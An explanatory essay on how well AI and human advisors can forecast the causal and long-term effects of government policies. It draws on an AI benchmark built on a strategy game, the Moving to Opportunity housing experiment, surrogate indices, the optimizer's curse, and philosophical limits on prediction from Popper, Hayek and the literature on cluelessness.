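A score of 0 in the first column matches a simple trend line, and a score of 0 in the second roughly matches guessing. Most models predicted better than chance whether a change would raise or lower an outcome. But in this main setting, all eleven predicted the size of the effect less accurately than if they had always assumed no effect. Their forecasts shifted too much, and by about as much for a placebo as for a real change. An advisor with this habit would predict large effects from changes that do little, such as renaming job centres.

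GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at ordinary forecasts of quantities but worse than most of the others at predicting the direction of effects, so a government couldn't pick the best causal forecaster from a leaderboard of ordinary forecasts. Li and colleagues call current models "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators".

With a manual containing Freeciv's rules and regularities from 447 other worlds, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to 0.13. This suggests that the models do poorly partly because they don't know how the game works, which is encouraging because an AI can learn that. But an AI forecasting a real economy would have no such rulebook or set of other worlds to learn from, and economists still disagree about what a minimum wage does.

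Results from a game may not transfer to real countries, whose leaders are less predictable than Freeciv's computer players. Li and colleagues did find that models with high overall scores also tended to do well on real-world forecasting, but they could compare only four to six models at a time. They also say that the benchmark doesn't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

### Whether better forecasts make better advice

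Li and colleagues also tested how well models give advice, which hardly anyone else has done. An AI player planned its next 20 turns in a game, then revised the plan either alone or with help from one of four models. The researchers played out each plan four times. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the player's score by 1.40 points compared with revising alone, and advice from Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting. With four advisors and one game, this result is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if good advice depends on understanding causes.

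In one game, the player mistook a conditional probability of losing a city for a certainty. Opus corrected the mistake and had the player spend its remaining gold on a single defender in the right place, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered.

A minister deciding on a subsidy scheme can get a good AI forecast of unemployment over the next few months for a few dollars. AI can probably also give her a useful opinion on whether the scheme would raise or lower unemployment. But she should treat its estimate of the number of jobs affected as a guess until there is a trial result to compare it with.

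## Estimating effects that appear decades later

A trial can show a minister within two years whether a job subsidy gets people into work. A trial of whether free preschool raises earnings at age 40 takes more than 35 years, and she has to decide long before it ends. Any advisor, human or AI, then has to estimate the effect without having seen it.

History provides limited evidence about a policy's long-term effects because it cannot be rerun without the policy, and few other cases are similar enough to compare. There are only about 200 countries, and those that built a national health service often did so while they were also getting richer, which makes the effects hard to separate. Conditions also change before the outcome is known. By the time economists know what preschool did for children born in 1985, the children now starting preschool will face a different labour market from the one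 that earlier group entered.

### Moving to Opportunity

An American housing experiment shows how misleading early results can be. Between 1994 and 1998, the Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 poor families in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All of them had children and lived in public or subsidized housing in areas where at least 40% of people were poor. The experiment, called Moving to Opportunity, assigned each family by lottery to one of three groups:

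- The experimental group received counselling and a voucher towards the rent on a private home. For the first year, they could use it only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%.
- Another group received an ordinary housing voucher, which they could use anywhere.
- The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

Researchers followed the families for years. Adults who moved to less poor areas had better physical and mental health, and their families were safer. But study after study found no significant effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older children, which suggested that neighbourhoods mattered less for economic success than many people had thought.

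The younger children hadn't started work yet. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to tax records up to 2012, when many of these children were in their twenties. Those whose families won the restricted voucher before they turned 13 earned $1,624 a year more than similar children in the control group. Only 48% of their families had used the voucher. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the children who moved gained $3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average of $11,270. They were also more likely to go to college.

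Children who were between 13 and 18 at the time of the lottery showed no gain. Their estimated incomes were $967 lower, though most of the differences for this age group were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that each year in a better area helps a child, but that the move itself does some harm by cutting off friends and familiar places. A child who moves at eight has ten years to make up for that harm, while one who moves at 16 has two. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because children who moved younger always spent longer in the new area. They might have done better because moving is less disruptive for a small child.

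An analyst with only the early data would have concluded that moving made families healthier and safer but no richer. To check this, Chetty and colleagues used only the data available up to 2008 and didn't separate the children by age, and they found no effect on the children's economic outcomes either. A finance ministry with that result might have cancelled the vouchers, or kept them for the health benefits without giving families with toddlers priority over families with teenagers.

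The later estimate is that moving an eight-year-old raises the child's lifetime earnings by about $302,000, or $99,000 at the time of the move with a 3% discount rate. The estimate is itself a long-run forecast, because the researchers had data on these people's incomes only up to their mid-twenties.

A more intelligent advisor could not have found the children's adult earnings in the early data, because the children had not earned them yet, but it might still have prevented the mistake. Chetty and Hendren had separately conducted an observational study of more than five million families who moved around the country, and its results led them to expect that younger children would gain more. An advisor with access to such records could have warned the ministry that "no effect" meant "no effect so far", and that it should pay attention to the children's ages.

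### Predicting the long term from the short term

Doctors often can't wait to see whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so they check whether it shrinks tumours. Tumour size is a surrogate, a short-term outcome that stands in for the one they care about. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to policy by combining several surrogates into one prediction. Suppose a government began an experiment with smaller classes only last year and wants to know whether they will help more pupils finish high school.

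1. Find a dataset of older pupils that contains their test scores and whether they later graduated. It doesn't need to include anyone who was in the experiment, or say how large the classes were.
2. Use it to work out how well maths and reading scores predict graduation. The resulting prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Calculate the index for every pupil in the experiment from their recent test scores.
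4. Subtract the average for pupils in normal classes from the average for pupils in small ones.

For example, suppose each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. If small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4 percentage points.

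The method depends on three assumptions. In the formulas below, W is whether a person gets the policy, S is their short-term outcomes, Y is their long-term outcome, and X is what we know about them beforehand. P is the dataset they are in, either the experiment (E) or the older observational data (O). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Y(1) is how a person would fare with the policy and Y(0) how they would fare without it, and likewise for S. Among similar people in the experiment, who gets the policy must have nothing to do with how they would fare either way. A lottery guarantees this.
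- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. Once we know a pupil's test scores, knowing whether she was in a small class must not help us predict whether she graduates. This means that the policy works entirely through the outcomes we measured.
- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. Pupils with the same scores and background must have the same chance of graduating in both datasets.

If we write the index as μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O], the effect of a policy assigned by a simple lottery is then

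E[μ(S, X) | W = 1, P = E] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0, P = E].

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment that had already finished. In the late 1980s, California randomly assigned people on welfare to a job programme called GAIN, and researchers tracked their employment for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

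Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and built an index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. They then used the index to estimate Riverside's nine-year effect from only its first few quarters of data. For comparison, they made a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of Riverside data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
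|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true figure seven and a half years early, while the naive estimate was almost twice as high. The programme helped people most at the beginning, and the index took into account that early jobs often don't last.

The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the true effect. After two quarters the index gave about half of it, and someone evaluating a new programme would have had no sure way to tell that the estimate was too low. Athey and colleagues prove that an analyst can't test the assumptions with the data they would normally have.

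With the full nine years of data, the researchers could test the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Surrogacy held up fairly well after six quarters, but comparability failed. The employment rate in Riverside ended up about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early results and backgrounds. The estimate may still have been good because a shortfall that affects everyone equally cancels out when the control group's results are subtracted from the treated group's. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so most of the estimate's precision came from that assumption.

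The method fails when a policy also affects the outcome through something the index doesn't measure. Suppose small classes also teach children to get on with others, and this raises the graduation rate by 3 points without affecting test scores. The true effect is then 7 points, but the index still gives 4. Suppose instead that a school drills its pupils for the test and teaches them nothing else. Their scores rise by the same amount, so the index again gives 4 points, but the true effect is zero. An AI advisor that searched thousands of policies for the one with the highest index would be quite likely to choose a policy like this drilling.

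Moving to Opportunity would have been a hard case for the same reason. Parents' earnings, the obvious surrogate, didn't rise, so an index built from them would have predicted no gain for the children.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices, recording which surrogates correctly predicted each long-term outcome in past studies. If six quarters of employment data had correctly predicted the long-term outcomes of twenty job programmes, we would have good reason to trust them for the next one. An AI could do much of the compiling, but it would need finished long-term studies to work from.

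### How long a policy lasts

A policy's effect in 2070 depends partly on whether it still exists then, and there is good evidence on how long policies survive. The economist Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. Whether a proposal gets 50.1% or 49.9% of the vote is mostly luck, so the proposals that barely failed show roughly what would have happened to those that barely passed if they had lost. Comparing all adopted policies with all rejected ones would be misleading, because adopted policies tend to be more popular.

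Policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later than policies that narrowly failed, according to Stanford IRiSS, a social-science institute at the university where Freitas-Groff did this research. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns across many policy topics and in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

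He thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Once a campaign is over, few politicians want to reopen the question, even if voters have changed their minds. Policies that got more news coverage before the vote were less persistent, which is consistent with this explanation.

An advisor could use these figures in a long-run estimate. Suppose a safety law saves 100 lives in every year it is in force, and the vote on it will be close. If it fails, a similar law might pass later anyway, so a narrow victory should not be credited with 100 lives a year indefinitely. If victory makes the law 40 percentage points more likely to be in force in a given year, it saves about 40 lives that year on average.

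The estimate for popular proposals should be lower. Those with more than 55% support are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail at first, and Freitas-Groff puts their persistence after a century at about a quarter less. A law can also remain in force after it has stopped having much effect. A fuel tax of five cents a gallon from 1935 might still be in force, but inflation would have removed most of its effect. An advisor can therefore predict with some confidence that a law will probably survive, but is much less able to predict what it will be doing by then. Persistence also makes bad advice more damaging, because a government that adopts a harmful law based on a two-year forecast may be stuck with it for generations.

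### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

It is hard to tell how good people have been at long-range forecasting. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that historical forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and that the statistics needed to check a precise one may no longer be reliable or available. The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski et al., 2024), which scored predictions collected from experts and other forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

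The forecasters in 1988 and 1997 estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, after at least one verifiable test. The 1997 group also estimated the probability of 40 possible border changes, such as a successful secession from Sudan or a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four experts on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts.

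Here are their average Brier scores over all three time spans (lower is better):

| Topic | Experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Expertise clearly improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not those about borders. Both got worse as the time span grew, but the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders. Even so, the border forecasts beat a formula that gave every case the average rate of change, even though the formula used the true rate, which nobody could have known in 1997.

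The results suggest that some facts about world politics are partly predictable a generation ahead. Nuclear programmes are probably among them because they take years and require facilities that other countries can often detect. A border can change suddenly after a war or the collapse of a government, and even people who know the region's history don't seem able to predict when.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that this evidence is thin. They chose things that change slowly, because nobody expected the forecasters to predict who would be the American president in 25 years. The forecasters spent only about an hour on each set of questions. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the risk was 3% had to write zero, and 65% of the answers were zero. The nuclear questions had only five positive outcomes over 25 years, all from India, Pakistan and North Korea.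 The researchers also rescored the forecasts against alternative histories. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

The study also tested no causal forecasts, such as how far sanctions would reduce a country's chance of building a bomb.

People often underestimate how quickly small risks add up over decades, an error AI could easily correct. If an event has a probability f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war therefore means a 22% risk over 25 years and a 63% risk over a century. It would still be difficult to know whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%, and whether it will stay the same.

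### The optimizer's curse

If researchers check twenty groups for an effect that doesn't exist, on average one will pass the usual test of significance by chance. Earlier researchers had divided the Moving to Opportunity families by sex, race and city, so Chetty and colleagues tested whether their result for young children could have come from examining so many groups. They found that chance would produce such strong results less than 1% of the time. They had also predicted the pattern before they returned to the data.

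An advisor that compares policies has a similar problem, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and the advisor's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the policy with the highest estimate favors estimates that are too high. On average, the recommended policy's estimate will be about 1.5 too high. If the units are billions of dollars, the ministry will on average expect about $1.5 billion more in benefits than it gets.

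The more policies an advisor compares, the more it tends to overrate the one that looks best. If 100 policies are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking one is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. With 1,000 policies, the figure is about 3.2. An AI advisor could compare far more policies than any human team, so it would need to make a larger correction.

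The standard correction is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimate for a particular policy, the advisor forms a view, called a prior, of how good policies of that kind usually are. Let m be their average true value, τ the standard deviation of their true values, x the estimate for this policy and σ the standard deviation of its error. If all the distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is

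m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (x − m).

This pulls every estimate towards the average, and pulls the least reliable ones furthest. In the example above, the ten policies are equally good, so τ is 0 and every corrected estimate is m, which removes the overrating. If τ and σ are equal, the corrected estimate is halfway between the original estimate and the average.

The correction can change which policy ranks first. Suppose a ministry is choosing between a tutoring scheme that has been tested in several trials and a plan for a new city whose benefits would mostly appear after 2060. The average policy has a value of 0.

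| | Estimate (x) | Error (σ) | Corrected, if τ = 1 | Corrected, if τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring scheme | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New city | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Without a correction, the city looks better than the tutoring scheme. Long-run estimates generally have larger errors, so omitting the correction favours policies whose benefits are distant and uncertain. With the correction, the tutoring scheme looks much better if policies vary only moderately in quality (τ = 1), but the city still looks slightly better if some policies are far better than others (τ = 3).

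So the advice depends on the prior, and the minister should ask where it came from. If the advisor learned the prior from published evaluations, and failed programmes were less likely to have one, m will be too high. If τ is too small, the advisor will mistake an exceptional policy for a lucky estimate. The advisor also has to know how large its own errors are, because if it is overconfident, it will set σ too low and correct too little.

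### What better data could do

Better data would help most with policies that resemble earlier ones. An AI could read old statutes, budgets and evaluations from many countries and find comparisons that no team of economists has had time to look for. It could also count how often each kind of policy had worked, including failures that got little attention, and so make a better initial estimate of whether a new policy would work. If governments linked school, health and tax records, researchers would have to guess less about which short-term outcomes matter.

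Better inference would get more out of the same records. A careful advisor would tell the minister how far its estimate depended on assuming surrogacy, and give her the wider range of estimates without that assumption. It would treat the absence of early effects on parents as only weak evidence about effects on their children. None of this requires superintelligence, though a superintelligent advisor would presumably do it more reliably and might think of causal paths that human researchers had missed. But an advisor in 2030 couldn't measure those paths if nobody had recorded the relevant facts at the time, such as how well a school's pupils got on with one another in 1985.

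Developers could learn more about AI's own skill at long-range forecasting by training a model only on text from before 1997 and giving it Tetlock's questions. This is the test Shulman described, with a gap of 25 years instead of one. They would have to keep every later document out of the training text, and the model would have far less to learn from than current models do. Testing more models would not add more events to the sample, because they would all be forecasting the same nine border changes.

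A superintelligent advisor would still find it hard to compare past cases with future ones, because past data can't show that the same early results will lead to the same outcomes in 2060. A new policy may itself change how people behave, and some outcomes may be unpredictable even with excellent data.

Governments can start reducing the shortage of long-term results now by allocating places by lottery whenever a new programme has more applicants than places, and by keeping the records. In 2016, Chetty, Hendren and Katz could measure the gains to young children because the housing department had run a lottery in the 1990s and kept records of who won.

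## Limits on long-range prediction that more intelligence may not remove

Good records and careful inference can improve a long-range forecast, but some limits may come from the world rather than the forecaster, and a superintelligence would face those too. Five arguments for such limits matter for policy, and some of the limits they describe would constrain a superintelligence much more than others.

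### Small errors that grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from halfway through so that he could re-examine part of it. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two looked nothing alike. The simulation had no randomness in it, but its equations magnified small differences, as many other complex systems do.

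Societies may magnify small differences into large ones. If they do, any forecast of a society's details will eventually be worthless, even if the forecaster understands perfectly how the society works, because nobody can measure its current state exactly. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives this as one reason to doubt that people can predictably influence the far future.

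Suppose that errors double every two years. (This rate is only for illustration, and nobody has measured one for societies.) An error that starts at e will be e × 2^(t/2) after t years. If a forecast is useless once its error reaches 10%, it will last this long:

| Error in the starting data | Years until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 |
| 0.0001% | 33 |
| 0.0000001% | 53 |

The starting data in each row is a thousand times more accurate than in the row above, but the forecast lasts only 20 years longer. A forecast that lasted a century would need starting data accurate to about one part in ten thousand trillion. A superintelligence could collect better data and write better equations, but it couldn't slow the doubling of errors, which is a property of the system it is forecasting.

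Averages can be predictable even when details are not. Meteorologists generally can't forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead, but they can be sure that Manchester will be warmer in July 2050 than in January 2050. They can also forecast that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, because the gas changes how much heat escapes into space whatever the weather. Some social quantities are similarly constrained. Everyone who will turn 70 in 2060 is already in their thirties, so a pensions ministry can estimate how many people will reach that age without knowing which ones.

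But a single close event can also shift a country's averages. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by winning Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million. Even a forecast of the Florida vote accurate to 0.1% could have been wrong by about 6,000 votes. In 2001 Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. An advisor asked in 1999 about American climate policy in 2005 couldn't have avoided this problem by forecasting averages instead of single events.

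The evidence on how quickly political forecasts lose accuracy is mixed. Tetlock has blamed "butterfly dynamics" for the failure of forecasts ten years ahead, but Tarsney points out that in Tetlock's data, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance while remaining significantly above it. In the 25-year forecasts, error grew much faster for borders than for nuclear programmes. So there is probably no single horizon beyond which everything is unpredictable.

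A superintelligence would therefore predict further ahead than people do, though for some subjects the gain could be small. It might be most useful for telling a minister which of her questions can be answered. She can also choose policies that need shorter forecasts. If engineers build a sea wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one, she needs a good estimate of the sea level in 2050 and can leave planning for 2100 to her successors.

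### Events that may be partly random

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict about geopolitical events such as elections. The remaining error is "irreducible", meaning that no forecaster can avoid it, because the events are partly random. They believe few real-world tasks are like chess, where speed matters a great deal and machines easily beat people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at this kind of forecasting, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple software.

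If they are right, even a perfect forecaster would look only slightly better than a good one. Let p be the true probability of an event and f the forecast. The average Brier score is then

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first part. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Over many such elections, a forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, and one who says 70% will score 0.21, the best possible average.

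The weakness of this argument is that p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Judging by national polls, a candidate may have a 70% chance of winning, while a campaign that has spoken to every voter in the closest districts knows that she will lose. Missing information and true randomness look the same in a forecaster's scores. To show that people are near the limit, one would have to show that nobody could obtain or use more information, which is very hard.

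Results so far don't show whether forecasting has a limit that more intelligence can't remove. AI now forecasts about as well as superforecasters, which could mean either that both have reached a limit or that AI is still improving and has only now reached the human level. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. That could also reflect a limit, but the AI reported relying heavily on the market for one of its forecasts, which may partly explain why it did no better.

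Forecasting skill matters up to some point. The Hindustan Times reports that in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from any limit, but the comparison does not show whether the superforecasters were close to one.

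Sceptics also cite a study by Goel, Reeves and others, which found that the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that these percentages refer to root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, not how often the forecasts were right. Suppose one forecaster gives every team a 50% chance, and another picks a favourite in each match, gives it 62%, and is right 62% of the time. The second forecaster's root mean squared error is only about 3% lower, but they could make a good living betting against the first.

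The post gives odds of about 70 to 30 that forecasting still has room to improve. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a reply to the blog's author, argues that he extrapolates too readily from AI's recent gains. Both positions are reasonable on present evidence, and a few more years of forecasting scores should help decide between them.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best evidence that more data and cleverer methods may not help much comes from a contest to predict what would happen to children and their families. The contest used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed their parents and teachers, tested the children, and visited their homes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass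 collaboration* that the organizers could set a fair test because they had data from when the children were 15 that no outsider had seen.

They gave the contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also revealed six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
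- how much material hardship it had suffered
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

The contestants had to predict the same outcomes for other families, and 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning.

The organizers scored each entry as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average).

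A perfect entry would score 1, and an entry no more accurate than guessing the average outcome would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the elaborate ones. It used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

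The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them hardly helped. Nearly every team made errors about the same families, usually those that had experienced something unusual. For example, most families were not evicted, and the models failed to identify most of those that were.

A better forecaster might have reduced this error, even though it looks irreducible. The contestants had outcomes for only about 2,000 families to learn from, and six times as many variables as families. The organizers had removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy. The methods also date from 2017. Salganik and colleagues say that predictability is likely to vary with the outcome, the data and the group of people.

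The result is a much bigger problem for a child-protection agency than for a finance ministry. The agency wants to know which child will be in trouble, and these models would often have picked the wrong one. A ministry usually wants to know an average effect. In Moving to Opportunity, nobody could have said which children would earn more after their families won a voucher, but the average gain for young children was clear. A superintelligence that predicted individual lives no better than the four-variable model could still give good advice on housing vouchers.

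### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where new knowledge affects it. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will come to know.

The second premise is plausible because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it. For example, how far a carbon tax will have cut emissions by 2070 depends partly on whether someone finds a cheap way to make steel without coal. An advisor that could describe the method today would already have invented it.

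Popper meant the argument to cover machines. A calculating machine can't predict its own future results, because it would have to do the work that produces them and would finish too late for the answer to be a prediction. He extended this to societies of predictors. He still thought some social forecasts were possible, such as economists' predictions of what a tax would do under stated conditions.

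A superintelligent advisor might make some future discoveries itself. When forecasting the effects of a tax, for example, it could work out a new steel process and include it in the forecast. This would help with inventions within its reach, but it would also change the history the advisor was forecasting, because the minister would now have the steel process as well as the tax. The advisor still wouldn't know what it would discover the year after. If several countries had superintelligences, each would also have to predict what the others were about to discover.

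A better reply is that people can often predict roughly when a discovery will come and how much difference it will make without knowing what it will be. An engineer who has watched the price of solar panels fall for decades can reasonably expect it to keep falling, even though she can't describe the next improvement. Popper's argument rules out only knowing the content of future knowledge, so people can still make forecasts from trends, though these give no warning of a discovery that breaks the trend.

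Forecasts of AI progress show how well people can predict the growth of knowledge in practice. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, were far too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that they hoped to make significant progress with ten people in two months. In recent years, by contrast, leading forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress. AI apparently matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench well before 2028, their typical guess. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but in September OpenAI claimed to have solved one.

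These failures are weaker evidence for Popper than they look. An event with a 5% chance happens 5% of the time, so a forecast can be sound even when the unlikely outcome occurs. Because AI's abilities tend to improve together, many wrong forecasts may also come from one mistake. The recent errors were mostly in the same direction, and a forecaster can correct a consistent error. People who reasoned from the steady gains that come with more computing power seem to have predicted AI progress better than those who started from historical base rates, although base rates usually work better in other fields.

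The correction isn't easy, however. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute say that if they tell an AI to assume rapid progress, it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what rapid progress would lead to. A superintelligence should be able to do better. But besides getting the speed of progress right, a forecast for 2070 would have to allow for technologies that nobody has thought of, and the advisor couldn't list them. The most it could do is give a wide range and explain which kinds of discovery would put the result outside it.

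### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is knowledge of particular times and places, which never reaches a central office. One of his examples was a shipper who earns his living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail half-empty. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, it changes daily, and statistics leave it out when they combine unlike things. Some of it is also hard to put into words. For example, a foreman may know from the sound of a kiln that it needs attention without being able to explain how.

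Hayek's argument against central planning also applies to forecasting. To predict exactly what a carbon tax will do, an advisor would need to know how thousands of firms could cut their emissions and what it would cost each of them. If only the firms' foremen know this, the advisor can't predict the tax's effects exactly, however intelligent it is.

Economists who favoured planning thought computers would answer Hayek's objection. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, the Polish economist Oskar Lange claimed that a computer could solve in under a second the equations that markets solve by trial and error. This missed Hayek's point, which was about the difficulty of getting the numbers to put into the equations. But governments and companies now collect many of those numbers. Shops record every sale, electricity meters send readings every half hour, and satellites can photograph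 half-empty ships.

Language models add the ability to read. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says its system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. He agrees that language models lack the unspoken sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. But he now thinks this matters less than he used to, because human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis that they don't have time to do and AI does.

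That is good evidence about public events over a few months, but it is less convincing about kilns. A firm that could cut its emissions cheaply may tell the government it can't, hoping for a weaker rule, and a more intelligent advisor can't read a fact the firm has kept off its computers. Some of the knowledge also doesn't exist yet. The foreman may never have wondered whether his kiln could run on gas, and will find out only when the tax gives him a reason to try. No sensor can detect that in advance, though a superintelligence that understood kilns well enough might work it out before he did.

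So modern computing has removed a large part of Hayek's obstacle but not all of it. An advisor can also recommend policies that need less of this knowledge. Under a carbon tax, for example, each factory finds its own cheapest way to cut emissions, so the government doesn't need to know the cheapest method for every factory, as it would if it told each one what to do. The advisor could still forecast that the factories with the cheapest methods would cut most, without knowing which factories they were. Hayek accepted predictions of this kind, which he called pattern predictions.

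### Consequences that reach beyond any forecast

An advisor that overcame all these obstacles for the next 50 years would still miss any later effects. Philosophers call this worry cluelessness. In 2000 James Lenman used it against consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that it affects other moral theories too, since any plausible theory gives consequences some weight.

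The argument begins with the fact that even trivial acts have enormous effects. If a man stops to help an old lady across the road, he delays her, himself and everyone they get in the way of by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds will almost certainly mean a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady. A new bus timetable would change the timing of people's days across a whole city within hours, and so would also change which children are conceived.

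Greaves shows that these unforeseen effects don't cancel out. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, their total will typically be about 0.8 × √n units from zero, a distance that grows with the number of effects. Suppose a policy will foreseeably save ten lives and also has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to save or lose one life. Those effects will typically add up to a net total of about 80 lives saved or lost, and the chance that the policy is beneficial overall is only 54%. With a million such effects, the chance is 50.4%.

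But the effects do cancel in expectation, which is what matters for a decision. The government has no reason to think the new timetable is more likely than the old one to lead to the birth of a dictator, so the policy's expected benefit is still ten lives. Lenman rejected this reasoning because it depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them.

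That principle can lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the books, the principle can put the chance that it is red at one half, because it is either red or not, or at one in ten, because there are ten colours. Greaves accepts that the rule fails in such cases but thinks it clearly works in others, such as a coin about which we know nothing. The stories about the timetable match each other as exactly as heads and tails do. She calls these cases simple cluelessness and doesn't think they are a problem for anyone. A superintelligence would be as clueless as we are about which children a timetable will produce, but that wouldn't make its advice worse.

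Greaves takes complex cluelessness more seriously. In these cases we have reasons to expect large indirect effects, but the reasons point in different directions and nobody knows how to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also changes the size of the population for generations. There are respectable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and either effect could outweigh the lives saved directly. Free nets from abroad might also weaken people's demands for a health service from their own government. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. She says that any large government decision raises the same problem, including whether to go to war or to raise taxes for schools.

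She suggests that someone in this position should perhaps hold a set of probabilities instead of one. The bednets would do more good than the alternative on some of these probabilities and less on others. A lenient rule would then permit either choice, and a strict rule would permit neither. On the rule she finds most promising, there is no fact about which choice is permitted, which would explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable. She also admits that choosing a career has the same structure, and that most people do it without despairing. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

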